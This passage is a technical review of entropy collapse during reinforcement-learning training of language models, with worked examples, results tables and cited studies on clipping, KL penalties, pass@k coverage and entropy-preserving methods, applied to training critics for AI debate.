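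### Three critiques, two of them equally good

Suppose a critic has three possible objections to an answer, and its first word determines which one it makes. It redoes the algebra with probability 0.70, criticizes the presentation with probability 0.25, and questions whether the proposed minimum is attainable with probability 0.05. The answer has both an algebra slip and an unattainable minimum, so the critic wins 60% of the time when it raises either of those problems and 50% of the time when it criticizes the presentation.

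The average win rate is 0.70 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.575. The changes below are for a learning rate of 1 and scale with it:

| Objection | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.70 | +0.025 | +0.0175 | +0.0069 |
| Presentation | 0.25 | −0.075 | −0.01875 | −0.0066 |
| Attainability | 0.05 | +0.025 | +0.00125 | −0.0003 |

The two good objections have the same advantage, but the critic makes the common one 14 times as often, so its logit rises 14 times as fast. The logit of the rare one rises so slowly that the objection becomes less probable, even though it wins more often than average.

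Entropy starts at 0.746 nats and falls at a rate of 0.0076 per unit of learning rate. The common winner accounts for 0.0048 of this fall and the penalty on the presentation complaint for 0.0030, while the rare winner offsets only 0.0001. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* similarly identifies tokens with positive advantage as the main cause of entropy collapse.

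Repeating the calculation over many small steps makes the loss of probability much larger. By the time the presentation complaint has fallen from 25% to 1%, the attainability check has fallen from 5% to 1.3%, and it would approach zero if training continued forever. For two actions with equal rewards, this rule keeps the difference between their values of exp(−z) constant. As the common objection's logit grows without limit, the rare one's logit therefore levels off just above its starting value.

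Some of this loss comes from the update rule, not from the goal of winning. The natural policy gradient changes each logit by η × A(a), without the factor π(a). The logits of both good objections then rise equally, so their odds stay at 14 to 1 and the attainability check ends at 6.7% instead of vanishing. Entropy still falls because the presentation complaint disappears. Cui and colleagues note that developers rarely use this method on language models because it requires second-order calculations that take a lot of compute.

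### Shared weights

The derivation so far assumes a tabular softmax policy, in which every action in every context has its own independent logit. In a real model, all the logits depend on the same weights. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general result. Their Theorem 1 is

ΔH(s) ≈ −α × E[A(s, a) × L(s, a′) × u(s, a)ᵀu(s, a′)]

The symbols are as follows:

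- s is the context, meaning the prompt and the text written so far.
- α is the learning rate.
- a and a′ are two actions that the policy samples independently in that context, and E averages over both.
- A(s, a) is the advantage of a.
- L(s, a′) is the log-probability of a′ minus the average log-probability.
- u(s, a) is the gradient of ln π(a | s) with respect to the weights, which is the direction that makes a more likely.
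- u(s, a)ᵀu(s, a′) is a dot product, and it is positive when making a more likely also tends to make a′ more likely.

The theorem allows a reward for one action to change the probability of another. It assumes a step small enough for a linear approximation, samples from the current policy, and an update computed from the context s alone.

Corollary 1 simplifies the result by assuming that the dot product is zero whenever a and a′ differ. The proof also treats the squared length of u as constant. This leaves

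ΔH(s) ∝ −E[π(a | s) × A(s, a) × L(s, a)]

which has the same form as the covariance formula. Taken literally, the assumption cannot hold. The vectors u average to zero over the policy, so if they were all perpendicular to one another, each of them would have to be zero. The formula does not depend on this shortcut, however, because Petrenko and colleagues prove it separately for a tabular softmax policy.

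The tabular assumption gives every context its own logits, so a preference for redoing algebra cannot spread to answers that only another argument can refute. This spread matters for debate. The simple formula therefore explains why the critic narrows on the answers it trains on, but not why it would lose a refutation it needs elsewhere. That loss depends on how training on some answers changes the critic's behavior on others through shared weights.

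Two tests on real models support the formula. Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, treated each full answer as one action, and found that the covariance stayed positive and followed a curve similar to the fall in entropy. Yu and colleagues compared predicted and measured changes across 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and the prediction had the right sign for 42 pairs, with a median error of 12.7%. Both tests used training with verifiable rewards, so they do not show how well the formula holds when the opponent is also learning.

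Published versions of the formula differ in how much weight they give each action. Xu and colleagues use a version with (1 − π)² in place of π. In the example with three critiques, the predicted fall in entropy is then 0.0048 instead of 0.0076, and most of it comes from the penalty on the presentation complaint. In both versions, the rare winner is the only one of the three critiques that raises entropy.

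A few tokens may account for most of the fall in entropy. In the first training step of one model, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 5.65 among the top 0.02% of tokens, compared with 0.003 across all tokens. If those top tokens include the ones where a critic commits to one objection, training could remove some of the critic's strategies while leaving most of its wording as varied as before.

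### Chance and empty groups

Training can also favour one of two equally persuasive objections by chance. Suppose a critic uses each objection half the time. The expected update is zero, but in any one batch a noisy judge will happen to prefer one of them. If the probabilities move to 60% and 40%, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, whichever objection benefits. Later batches may reverse the change, but nothing systematically restores the even split. As one objection becomes rarer, fewer groups contain both, so training has fewer chances to reverse the change.

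This drift is probably weak compared with the other causes. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models random rewards, which carry no information about quality. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a newly initialized model, whose next-token probabilities were nearly uniform. It fell in pretrained models, but they attribute this mainly to clipping.

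Groups with identical rewards make an earlier drop in entropy harder to reverse, because a critic that writes eight versions of one objection will often get eight identical verdicts. These groups do not lower entropy themselves. More generally, Chen, Shi and colleagues cite a result that the length of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. At an entropy of 0.01 nats, the gradient's length is therefore at most 0.02, however much reward an untried argument would bring.

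### Repeated updates and clipping

Generating text takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from one batch of samples. The first update changes the model, but later updates still use the advantages computed for the old one. In the example above, the average win rate rises as the algebra objection becomes more common, so the objection's advantage should shrink below 0.025, but the second update still uses 0.025.

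Petrenko and colleagues argue that this reuse amplifies entropy collapse, and in their experiments a method that used each batch only once kept considerably more entropy than GRPO. *Revisiting Entropy* found that more updates per batch speed up whatever change in entropy is already under way, including a rise. But Xu and colleagues saw almost the same collapse with one update per batch as with eight. They used a learning rate 2.83 times as high for the single-update runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reuse, but it does show that entropy can collapse without reuse.

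GRPO uses clipping, a safeguard from the earlier algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to keep repeated updates from moving the model too far. Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high, and one with a negative advantage stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε_low. A common value for both ε_high and ε_low is 0.2.

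Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every ratio stays within these limits, then

(1 − ε_low) × H_old ≤ H_new ≤ (1 + ε_high) × H_old

With limits of 0.2, one batch can remove at most a fifth of the entropy in a given context. This offers little protection over a whole run, because ten such losses in a row would leave 11% of the original entropy and 20 would leave about 1%. A token's probability can also move past the limits in practice. Clipping cancels the token's own contribution but does not undo a change that has already gone too far, and updates on other tokens can still move its probability through the shared weights.

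Clipping can also cause entropy to fall. An upper limit of a 20% increase allows a token with probability 0.05 to reach only 0.06 in one batch, but it never restricts a token with probability above 0.83, because a 20% increase would take it past 1. The upper limit therefore mainly blocks updates that would make rare, successful tokens more common. The lower limit has the opposite effect on entropy, because it prevents some unsuccessful rare tokens from becoming rarer still.

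Park and colleagues prove both effects for simplified updates in contexts where one token has most of the probability. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the proof applies when that token has a probability of about 98.7% or more. Such contexts are common in practice. In a 3-billion-parameter model, one token had at least 99% of the probability in 63% of contexts before training and 86% after 360 steps.

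They also tested clipping with a real model and optimizer. They copied the model after its first update and changed only the clipping rule for the second. The upper limit lowered entropy by 0.0016 nats, and the lower limit raised it by 0.0005. With symmetric limits of 0.2, random rewards reduced entropy in models from three families. If a debate judge's votes are partly random, the random votes could therefore lower a critic's entropy even though they carry no information about which critique is better.

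### Rounding errors

Many training programs store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. If the software rounds the log-probabilities before calculating the clipping ratio, the ratio comes out slightly too high on average. Petrenko and colleagues prove this assuming the rounding errors are evenly spread. The errors in the logarithm are symmetric, but after exponentiation a positive error raises the ratio more than an equal negative error lowers it. This bias favours lower entropy because successful tokens reach the upper clipping limit too early and unsuccessful ones reach the lower limit too late.

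The average error is very small. For a token with probability 0.05, their formula gives a bias of about 0.002%, which alone seems unlikely to collapse a model. Rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Yet when they removed the rounding and also switched training to a more precise 16-bit format, one algorithm went from losing entropy to gaining it. Some reported collapses may therefore be partly software artifacts. A debate experiment would need to rule this out before attributing a loss of entropy to the game.

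### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers sometimes subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which averages ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the trained model's outputs, where π_ref is the starting model, also called the reference model. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

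At the optimum, r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) must be the same for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total. Solving for π gives

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

The odds between two outputs are therefore their original odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For the three critiques, the optimum is:

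| | Algebra | Presentation | Attainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | 93% | 0.0015% | 7% |

The penalty stops the rare objection's probability from falling towards zero, because two equally rewarded outputs keep their original odds relative to each other. It does not make them equally common, so an argument that was rare at the start stays rare unless it receives a higher reward than the competing arguments.

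With a weak penalty, the policy that maximizes the objective puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward outputs, even when rewards differ only slightly. A perfect optimizer that tried every output would reach the same result, so poor exploration is not the cause. In debate, small differences in win rate may reflect the judge's taste. If a valid objection wins 50% of the time and an equally valid but more fluent one wins 60%, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 almost never uses the first.

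A stronger penalty preserves more variety but makes it harder to learn a rare refutation. Suppose the starting model writes the refutation with probability 0.00001, and the refutation wins 90% of the time while every other objection wins 10%. At β = 0.1, even the optimal critic would use the refutation only 3% of the time. At β = 0.05, it would use it 99% of the time. The formula also assumes that training can reach the optimum, but training can't reinforce a refutation that the critic never samples.

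Cui and colleagues found that a KL penalty kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy in mathematics training, and they left it out by default.

### Why a contest can require a mixture

Against a fixed checker, a model loses nothing by always giving the single best output. Its expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for its possible outputs, which cannot exceed the largest of those rewards. Petrenko and colleagues note that an optimal policy for such a problem needs no randomness. Entropy matters in this setting only because it helps the model find the best output during training.

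In debate, the reward for an argument depends on what the opponent does. Suppose a proposer hides a flaw in one of two steps, and the critic has time to inspect only one. The critic wins if it picks the flawed step. If the flaw is in step 1 with probability p and the critic inspects step 1 with probability q, it catches the flaw with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the critic inspects step 1 with probability q = 0.5, it catches half of the flaws whatever the proposer does. If it always inspects step 1, the proposer can move every flaw to step 2 and never be caught. A critic that inspects step 1 in 90% of cases is guaranteed to catch only 10% of flaws. To get the highest guaranteed catch rate, the critic's strategy must have the maximum entropy for two options, ln 2 (about 0.69 nats).

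The example assumes the critic must choose before it knows where the flaw is. If it can check both steps, it should always do so and has no reason to randomize. In the formal version of debate that Irving and colleagues describe, an optimal critic can likewise search every possible critique after seeing the answer. A real critic that reasons privately may come close to this on a short mathematics solution. It is more likely to need to randomize on a large program or a long research report, where it cannot examine everything.

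While the proposer puts most of its flaws in step 1, inspecting step 1 is both common and successful, so entropy falls. When the proposer moves its flaws to step 2, inspecting step 1 starts to lose and the rarer choice of inspecting step 2 starts to win. The covariance in the entropy formula then becomes negative, so further updates raise entropy. A changing opponent can therefore reverse the narrowing that occurs against a fixed checker, although gradient training in such games may also cycle without settling.

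The further the critic has narrowed, the more slowly it recovers. If it still inspects step 2 in 10% of cases when all the flaws move there, that choice has an advantage of 0.9, and its logit rises by 0.09 per unit of learning rate, averaged over all possible samples. If it inspects step 2 in only 0.1% of cases, the advantage is slightly larger, but the logit rises 90 times more slowly on average. At that rate, more than 99% of groups of eight samples would contain no inspection of step 2, and if the judge rules consistently, those groups would cause no update.

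## Measurements from mathematics, coding and search training

Entropy should fall whenever a model's common outputs are also its better ones, and training runs on mathematics and code fit this prediction closely. Cui and colleagues took the broadest set of measurements, on eleven base models (models trained only to predict text) from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered mathematics or coding problems, and an automatic check set the reward. In each round, the researchers collected eight answers to each of 512 problems and discarded any problem whose answers were all right or all wrong. They used no KL penalty or any other means of keeping entropy up.

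In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling until it was close to zero. Averaged over the eleven models, the losses and gains within 2,400 updates came at about the same time:

| Updates completed | Share of the entropy loss | Share of the accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 73% | 76% |
| 800 | 94% | 93% |

A debate critic that followed this schedule would lose most of its entropy in the first twelfth of training. If the proposer took longer than that to find an unusual kind of lie, the critic's range of arguments would already have narrowed.

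### The fitted relation between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on test problems, R, against its entropy, H, and found that one type of curve fitted all their runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The coefficients a and b differ between models. exp(H) is the effective number of options for the next token, so the formula means accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. At zero entropy, exp(H) equals 1, so accuracy cannot rise above b − a.

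Suppose a model scores 40% when its entropy is 0.5 nats and 50% when its entropy is 0.3. Solving for the two coefficients gives a = 0.335 and b = 0.952, which puts the ceiling at about 62%. A developer could calculate this ceiling long before the model reached it. Cui and colleagues tested such forecasts on the Qwen2.5 family by fitting the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicting the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

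Three training algorithms produced the same curve for one 7-billion-parameter model, so the coefficients seem to reflect the model and its training data more than the algorithm. The coefficients also changed smoothly with model size within the Qwen2.5 family.

Cui and colleagues conclude that models gain accuracy by losing entropy and stop improving when the entropy runs out, but the close fit does not prove this. Two quantities that both change quickly at first and slowly later will form a smooth curve when plotted against each other, even if neither causes the other. In the six-algorithm comparison by Yu and colleagues, ranking the algorithms by final score did not give the same order as ranking them by entropy. The larger model still solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems after training with the algorithm that drove entropy almost to zero.

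The relation may also be specific to certain models. Cui and colleagues say it is not necessarily universal, because entropy followed different patterns in studies that used other starting models or training data from outside the model. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* found that Qwen3 models behaved much like Qwen2.5 in training but a distilled Llama model behaved quite differently.

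Debate training has no obvious counterpart to R. Accuracy on a fixed test rises as a model improves, but a critic's win rate also depends on the proposer. If both debaters improve equally, the win rate can stay level while both lose entropy, and the formula would have no change in win rate to predict.

### What happens when entropy runs low

A search agent makes more choices than a model solving an equation, because it decides what to look up, reads the results and searches again. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recorded a drop in one such agent's entropy from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 training steps, which cut the effective number of options per token from 1.21 to 1.07.

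According to Verma, the agent fell back on its usual queries and first guesses. The attempts in each group became alike and earned similar rewards, so the agent had little left to learn from. The run didn't crash, and the reward could still look healthy. This sequence would worry a debate developer, but the explanation for the stall is plausible but untested, because Verma reports no count of distinct queries for the run and has no matched run with higher entropy. In some of Verma's other runs, low entropy accompanied useful improvement, while one agent that kept its entropy had erratic accuracy.

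Verma also found an early warning sign in four later versions of the agent, where the number of searches per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward collapsed. A debate developer could similarly track how often the critic uses each kind of objection, without waiting for win rates to change. The 15-step lead comes from failed variants of a single agent, so the lead in debate could be quite different.

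A model can also lose its entropy before reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu trained two coding models to imitate example answers for between one and about six passes through the data, then applied GRPO to each version. With more imitation training, the best pass@10 that one of the models reached under GRPO fell from 0.806 to 0.481, averaged over three random seeds. Versions that scored higher before GRPO tended to score lower after it.

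Aphale and Liu explain this through the variation in rewards within a group. If an answer succeeds with probability p and the group has g answers, the expected variance is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

For groups of eight, the expected variance of rewards within a group is 0.22 when the success rate p is 0.5 but 0.017 when p is 0.02. At the lower rate, 85% of groups contain no correct answer and cause no update. A developer who starts debate training from the critic with the best initial score could therefore be choosing one with little room to learn. The experiment doesn't isolate entropy as the cause, though, because longer imitation also changes other things about a model.

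### One attempt and 256 attempts

Higher accuracy can mean that a model solves new problems or that it solves the same ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, separated the two by comparing pass@k before and after training with verifiable rewards. Their mathematics tests used six sets of problems and models from two families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the same prompts and sampling settings before and after training, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

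The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every set of problems as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Coding and image-based mathematics showed the same pattern.

To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on 821 problems that it had not trained on:

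| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 450, the model could solve about 43 fewer of these problems within 256 attempts. The first 150 steps produced more than four fifths of the gain in pass@1 but less than a sixth of the eventual loss in pass@256. Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on the new ones. At step 150, three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared had no loss in pass@256 on the new problems.

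They also listed which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 in at least one attempt and a trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a block of coding problems, the model solved one new problem after training and no longer solved four others.

Yue and colleagues conclude from this that training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They also measured how probable a trained model's solutions were under the starting model, and found that the starting model already tended to write similar ones, though they checked only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts. This supports teaching critics rare refutations from examples.

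Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. On one set of competition problems, this meant increasing the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. One likely reason is that a higher temperature makes every word choice more random but barely raises the chance of sampling a method that has become very improbable. For a critic, restoring entropy at the end of training might bring back varied wording but not the lost refutations.

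### Lucky guesses and longer training

A model given many attempts at a problem can get it right by luck. Answers in AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get a given problem right within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A starting model could therefore appear to solve more problems simply because its answers are more scattered.

Lucky guesses probably do not account for the whole pattern, though they may inflate some of the scores. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without showing any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 of 30 followed a similar pattern. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On a set of school-level problems, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's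 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every unit test.

The dispute over longer training is harder to settle. *Ring-Zero* (2026) contrasts the conclusion of Yue and colleagues with the argument in *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues, that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. It reports both effects in a trillion-parameter model, whose pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off while its pass@1 kept climbing. The model first became able to solve new problems and then solved them more reliably. However, the study tracked pass@1024 only early in training, so coverage may have fallen later, as it did in the smaller model that Yue and colleagues trained.

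*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found that models learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others, so a drop in pass@256 can also hide real gains. To test which updates cause the losses, the paper restricted training to problems that the model had solved a given number of times in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower it, with larger drops at higher success rates. This suggests that the risk for a critic comes from practising familiar refutations long after it has mastered them.

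*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues that training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer is present but less common. The second case resembles a critic that usually raises the wrong objection to a particular flaw and rarely raises the correct one.

By late 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether training mostly sharpens existing abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) supports the view that it does. It finds that training changes a model's final output probabilities but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. If the same is true of critics, a critic that has stopped raising an objection might still represent the flaw internally, and further training might recover the objection fairly easily.

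Together, the measurements show that coverage can rise or fall, depending on how long training lasts and which problems it uses. Both outcomes occurred within the group-size experiments by Plyusov and colleagues. It is still an open question whether reinforcement learning can produce reasoning that the starting model would never have sampled.

### Counting solution methods

Pass@k cannot detect the loss of a method if another method still solves the problem. Entropy is not a reliable substitute, although *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls it a direct proxy for the variety of reasoning paths. Several recent studies instead count the methods, usually by having language models summarize the main idea of each solution and then group the summaries.

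The result depends on what counts as a different method. Under the instructions in *FlowBalance* (2026), solutions that differ only in notation, wording, length or the order of equivalent calculations count as the same method. Solving a geometry problem with coordinates and solving it without them count as different methods, as do counting cases directly and using generating functions.

Different models can group the same solutions differently. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) had two models group the same summaries of solutions to 123 competition problems. Agreement between their groupings averaged 0.72, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. That is high enough to detect large changes in the number of methods, but a small change could come from the grouping.

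*EliteReplay* (2026) defines a useful counterpart to pass@k. Its measure, U@k, is the expected number of different correct strategies among k samples. If a model produces n samples and n_s of them are correct and use strategy s, then

U@k = Σ [1 − C(n − n_s, k) / C(n, k)]

where the sum runs over strategies. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 32 times, using one method 29 times, another twice and a third once. Its U@8 is 1.69. If it used the three methods about equally often, U@8 would be 2.93. Pass@8 is 1 in both cases, so only U@8 shows the difference.

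Comparisons of models before and after training suggest that they lose some methods and gain others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter base model with a version trained on mathematics, using 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question on average, but some of its methods did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers.

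Those methods may have been rare in the base model rather than new, since a method that it uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of being absent from 16 answers. That would still be encouraging for debate, because it would mean that reinforcement learning can make rare methods more common while reducing the total number of methods.

Variety can also increase when the reward encourages it. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) trained a model with a method that promotes novelty and then compared pairs of correct solutions to the same competition problems. After training, the two solutions in a pair were more likely to use different approaches. The evidence is weak because there were only 25 usable pairs before training and 51 after.

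The strategy counts by Yu and colleagues suggest that ordinary mathematics training reduces the number of methods a model uses, but by much less than the entropy curves alone would imply.

### From solved problems to refuted lies

A model needs only one way to solve a mathematics problem, so losing a second may do no harm. Similarly, a critic needs only one refutation of a given false answer, but different kinds of flaw need different refutations. The set of problems a model can solve at all is therefore more relevant to debate than the number of methods it has for each. The closest parallel to losing a refutation is losing the ability to solve a problem, as with the four AIME problems that the starting model could solve and the trained model could not.

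Losing four of 23 problems is a modest setback in mathematics, where the test fixes how often each problem appears, but in debate the proposer chooses which lies to tell. Suppose a critic can refute 23 equally common families of lies, then loses its refutations for four of them. It can still refute 83% of the original mix, but if the proposer tells only lies from the four lost families, the critic can refute none. An average drop of a few points in coverage could therefore matter far more in debate than on a mathematics test.

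The starting models overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts. A critic often gets just one, so in a typical debate the trained critic would probably do better than the model it was trained from. Most of the problems that the trained models could no longer solve were ones the starting models had rarely solved. On Minerva, Yue and colleagues found fewer problems with low success rates after training and more with a success rate of zero.

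Losing such a refutation would make little difference at first. It would matter later if the proposer started to rely on the lie and the critic no longer wrote the refutation often enough to relearn it.

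## Experiments that keep entropy high during training

In ordinary training runs, entropy and coverage often fall together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. A better test keeps entropy high during training and everything else the same. If low entropy holds a model back, the model trained this way should solve more problems. Several experiments come close to this design, although every method of raising entropy also changes what the model learns from its successes and failures.

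### A higher limit for rare tokens

The usual starting point is DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. It keeps the lower clipping limit at the standard 0.2 but raises the upper limit to 0.28, so a successful token's probability can grow by 28% per batch instead of 20%. The upper limit mainly holds back rare, successful tokens.

A higher limit would help a critic relearn a refutation, but it would not bring the first success any sooner. If each success raised the refutation's probability by 28%, going from 0.001 to 0.05 would take 16 successes instead of the 22 needed at 20%. The critic would still need 125 groups of eight, on average, to get its first success.

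Petrenko and colleagues made a fairly clean comparison on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to complete tasks in simulated apps and unit tests check the result. Their version of DAPO differs only in its upper clipping limit from LOOP, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, entropy fell 53% under LOOP and rose 40% under DAPO. The model trained with LOOP completed 40% of the normal test tasks and 19% of the harder ones, while the one trained with DAPO completed 51% and 28%. With 32 billion parameters, the scores were 66% and 45% for LOOP and 73% and 52% for DAPO.

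An older model, Qwen2.5, serves as a control because its entropy did not collapse rapidly under LOOP. DAPO did not help with this model, scoring 74% and 50% against LOOP's 75% and 50%. The higher limit therefore helped only where entropy would otherwise have collapsed rapidly, as one would expect if the collapse was hurting performance.

### Steering entropy towards a target

A fixed limit can overshoot. In the larger Qwen3 model, DAPO's entropy reached about four times its starting value. Petrenko and colleagues designed two methods that respond to entropy as it changes. ADAPO raises the upper clipping limit by 5% whenever entropy is below its starting value and lowers it by 5% whenever entropy is above, within a range of 0.2 to 0.32. REPO changes the advantage instead:

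A_REPO(s, a) = A(s, a) − β × L(s, a)

L is again the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability, and β sets the strength of the correction. Rare tokens have a negative L, so they receive a bonus.

REPO-R, the version tested, makes the correction proportional to the size of the advantage. It multiplies a successful token's advantage by 1 − ζ ln π and an unsuccessful token's by 1 + ζ ln π, where π is the token's probability. At ζ = 0.05, a token with probability 0.05 gets 15% more credit for a success and a 15% smaller penalty for a failure. For a token with probability 0.9, the correction is 0.5%. The training program doubles ζ when entropy is too low and halves it when entropy is too high.

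REPO-R builds on GRPO and ADAPO on DAPO, so each has a natural baseline. The table gives the average share of AppWorld tasks completed over three runs, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B) and the change in entropy for the larger model:

| Algorithm | 8B, normal | 8B, harder | 32B, normal | 32B, harder | Entropy change, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | 21% | 67% | 46% | −57% |
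| GRPO with entropy bonus | 48% | 26% | 71% | 49% | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49% | 25% | 73% | 54% | +7% |
| DAPO | 51% | 28% | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53% | 30% | 78% | 58% | +102% |
| RLOO | 53% | 32% | 77% | 61% | −36% |

REPO-R and ADAPO beat their baselines at both model sizes, but the standard deviation between runs was up to six points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A plain entropy bonus, which adds entropy to the training objective, did about as well as REPO-R on the smaller model.

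RLOO has no mechanism for preserving entropy, but it makes only one update from each batch, so every update uses fresh data. The larger model lost 36% of its entropy under RLOO and still had the best average on the harder tasks. Its best result on those tasks, 71%, was a record for the benchmark at the time. Fresh data may therefore matter at least as much as entropy.

Xu and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. Over six sets of problems, GRPO averaged 45.5% with eight updates per batch and 50.1% with one update per batch and a higher learning rate, although entropy collapsed in both cases. Training with DAPO's clipping limits and eight updates per batch averaged 49.8%.

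Their own method, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization, allows a fairer test because it can use the same single update and learning rate. It estimates whether the update on each token will raise or lower entropy, then adds up the expected increases, U, and the expected decreases, D. From these it computes

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ. If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. This balancing raised the average from 50.1% to 52.4% in one model and from 50.1% to 51.9% in another. With the update schedule held constant, then, controlling entropy was worth about two points.

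Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) did the longest training runs, in *STARE*, and also found that a small correction was enough. Their method takes the least probable 10% of tokens in successful answers and multiplies their advantages by 1.1, but only while average entropy is below 0.3 nats. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps with and without this correction. In the uncorrected baseline, entropy approached zero within 1,000 steps, and accuracy on the AIME competition problems stopped improving at about the same time. With the correction, entropy stayed near 0.3 and accuracy kept rising, reaching 44.2% on AIME 2024 against 37.1% for the baseline. Pass@32 was also higher throughout. In six set-ups with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method raised average accuracy by 3.4 to 5.9 points.

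In one of the larger models, the tokens given the extra weight included "but", "instead" and "verification", which often come where a solution changes direction. A critic might use such words before switching to a different objection. It could also write "but" more often and still return to the same objection.

### Learning again after the first task

Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy over the whole run matters more than entropy at the end. At successive checkpoints, they summed each run's entropy up to that point and found that the sum correlated with test accuracy, more strongly on AppWorld than on AIME. The correlation probably overstates the effect, because entropy is never negative, so the sum grows throughout training, and accuracy usually rises too.

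Their experiment with two tasks is more informative for debate, where a critic has to learn again whenever the proposer changes its lies. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME-style problems, continued training the best checkpoint on AppWorld, then repeated this in the opposite order. In both orders, models trained first with GRPO did poorly on the second task. Those trained first with DAPO, and especially with REPO-R, still had plenty of entropy and learned the second task better. The choice of algorithm for one task can therefore limit what a model learns from the next, but the checkpoints differed in more than entropy, so the result does not show that entropy was the cause.

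Lost entropy may also be recoverable. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Luo and colleagues trained, STARE began restoring entropy to its target around step 3,500, and accuracy rose at the same time.

Some methods raise entropy and then deliberately lower it. Chen, Shi and colleagues made the clipping limits depend on each token's probability and used them to raise entropy in the first half of training and reduce it in the second. The model trained this way scored 33.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.5% using DAPO's limits and 24.4% using GRPO. The method also raised the score on a coding benchmark from 15.8% to 24.8%. Lowering entropy late in training makes sense when the test is fixed, because the model can settle on the good solutions it has found. In debate, it would leave the critic least flexible late in training, when a new lie is most likely to go unchallenged.

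### When more entropy does harm

On AIME, the larger Qwen3 model did worse the more its entropy rose:

| Algorithm | Entropy change | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +28% | 53% | 39% |
| GRPO | +40% | 51% | 36% |
| REPO-R | +117% | 49% | 35% |
| ADAPO | +198% | 46% | 34% |
| DAPO | +519% | 43% | 31% |

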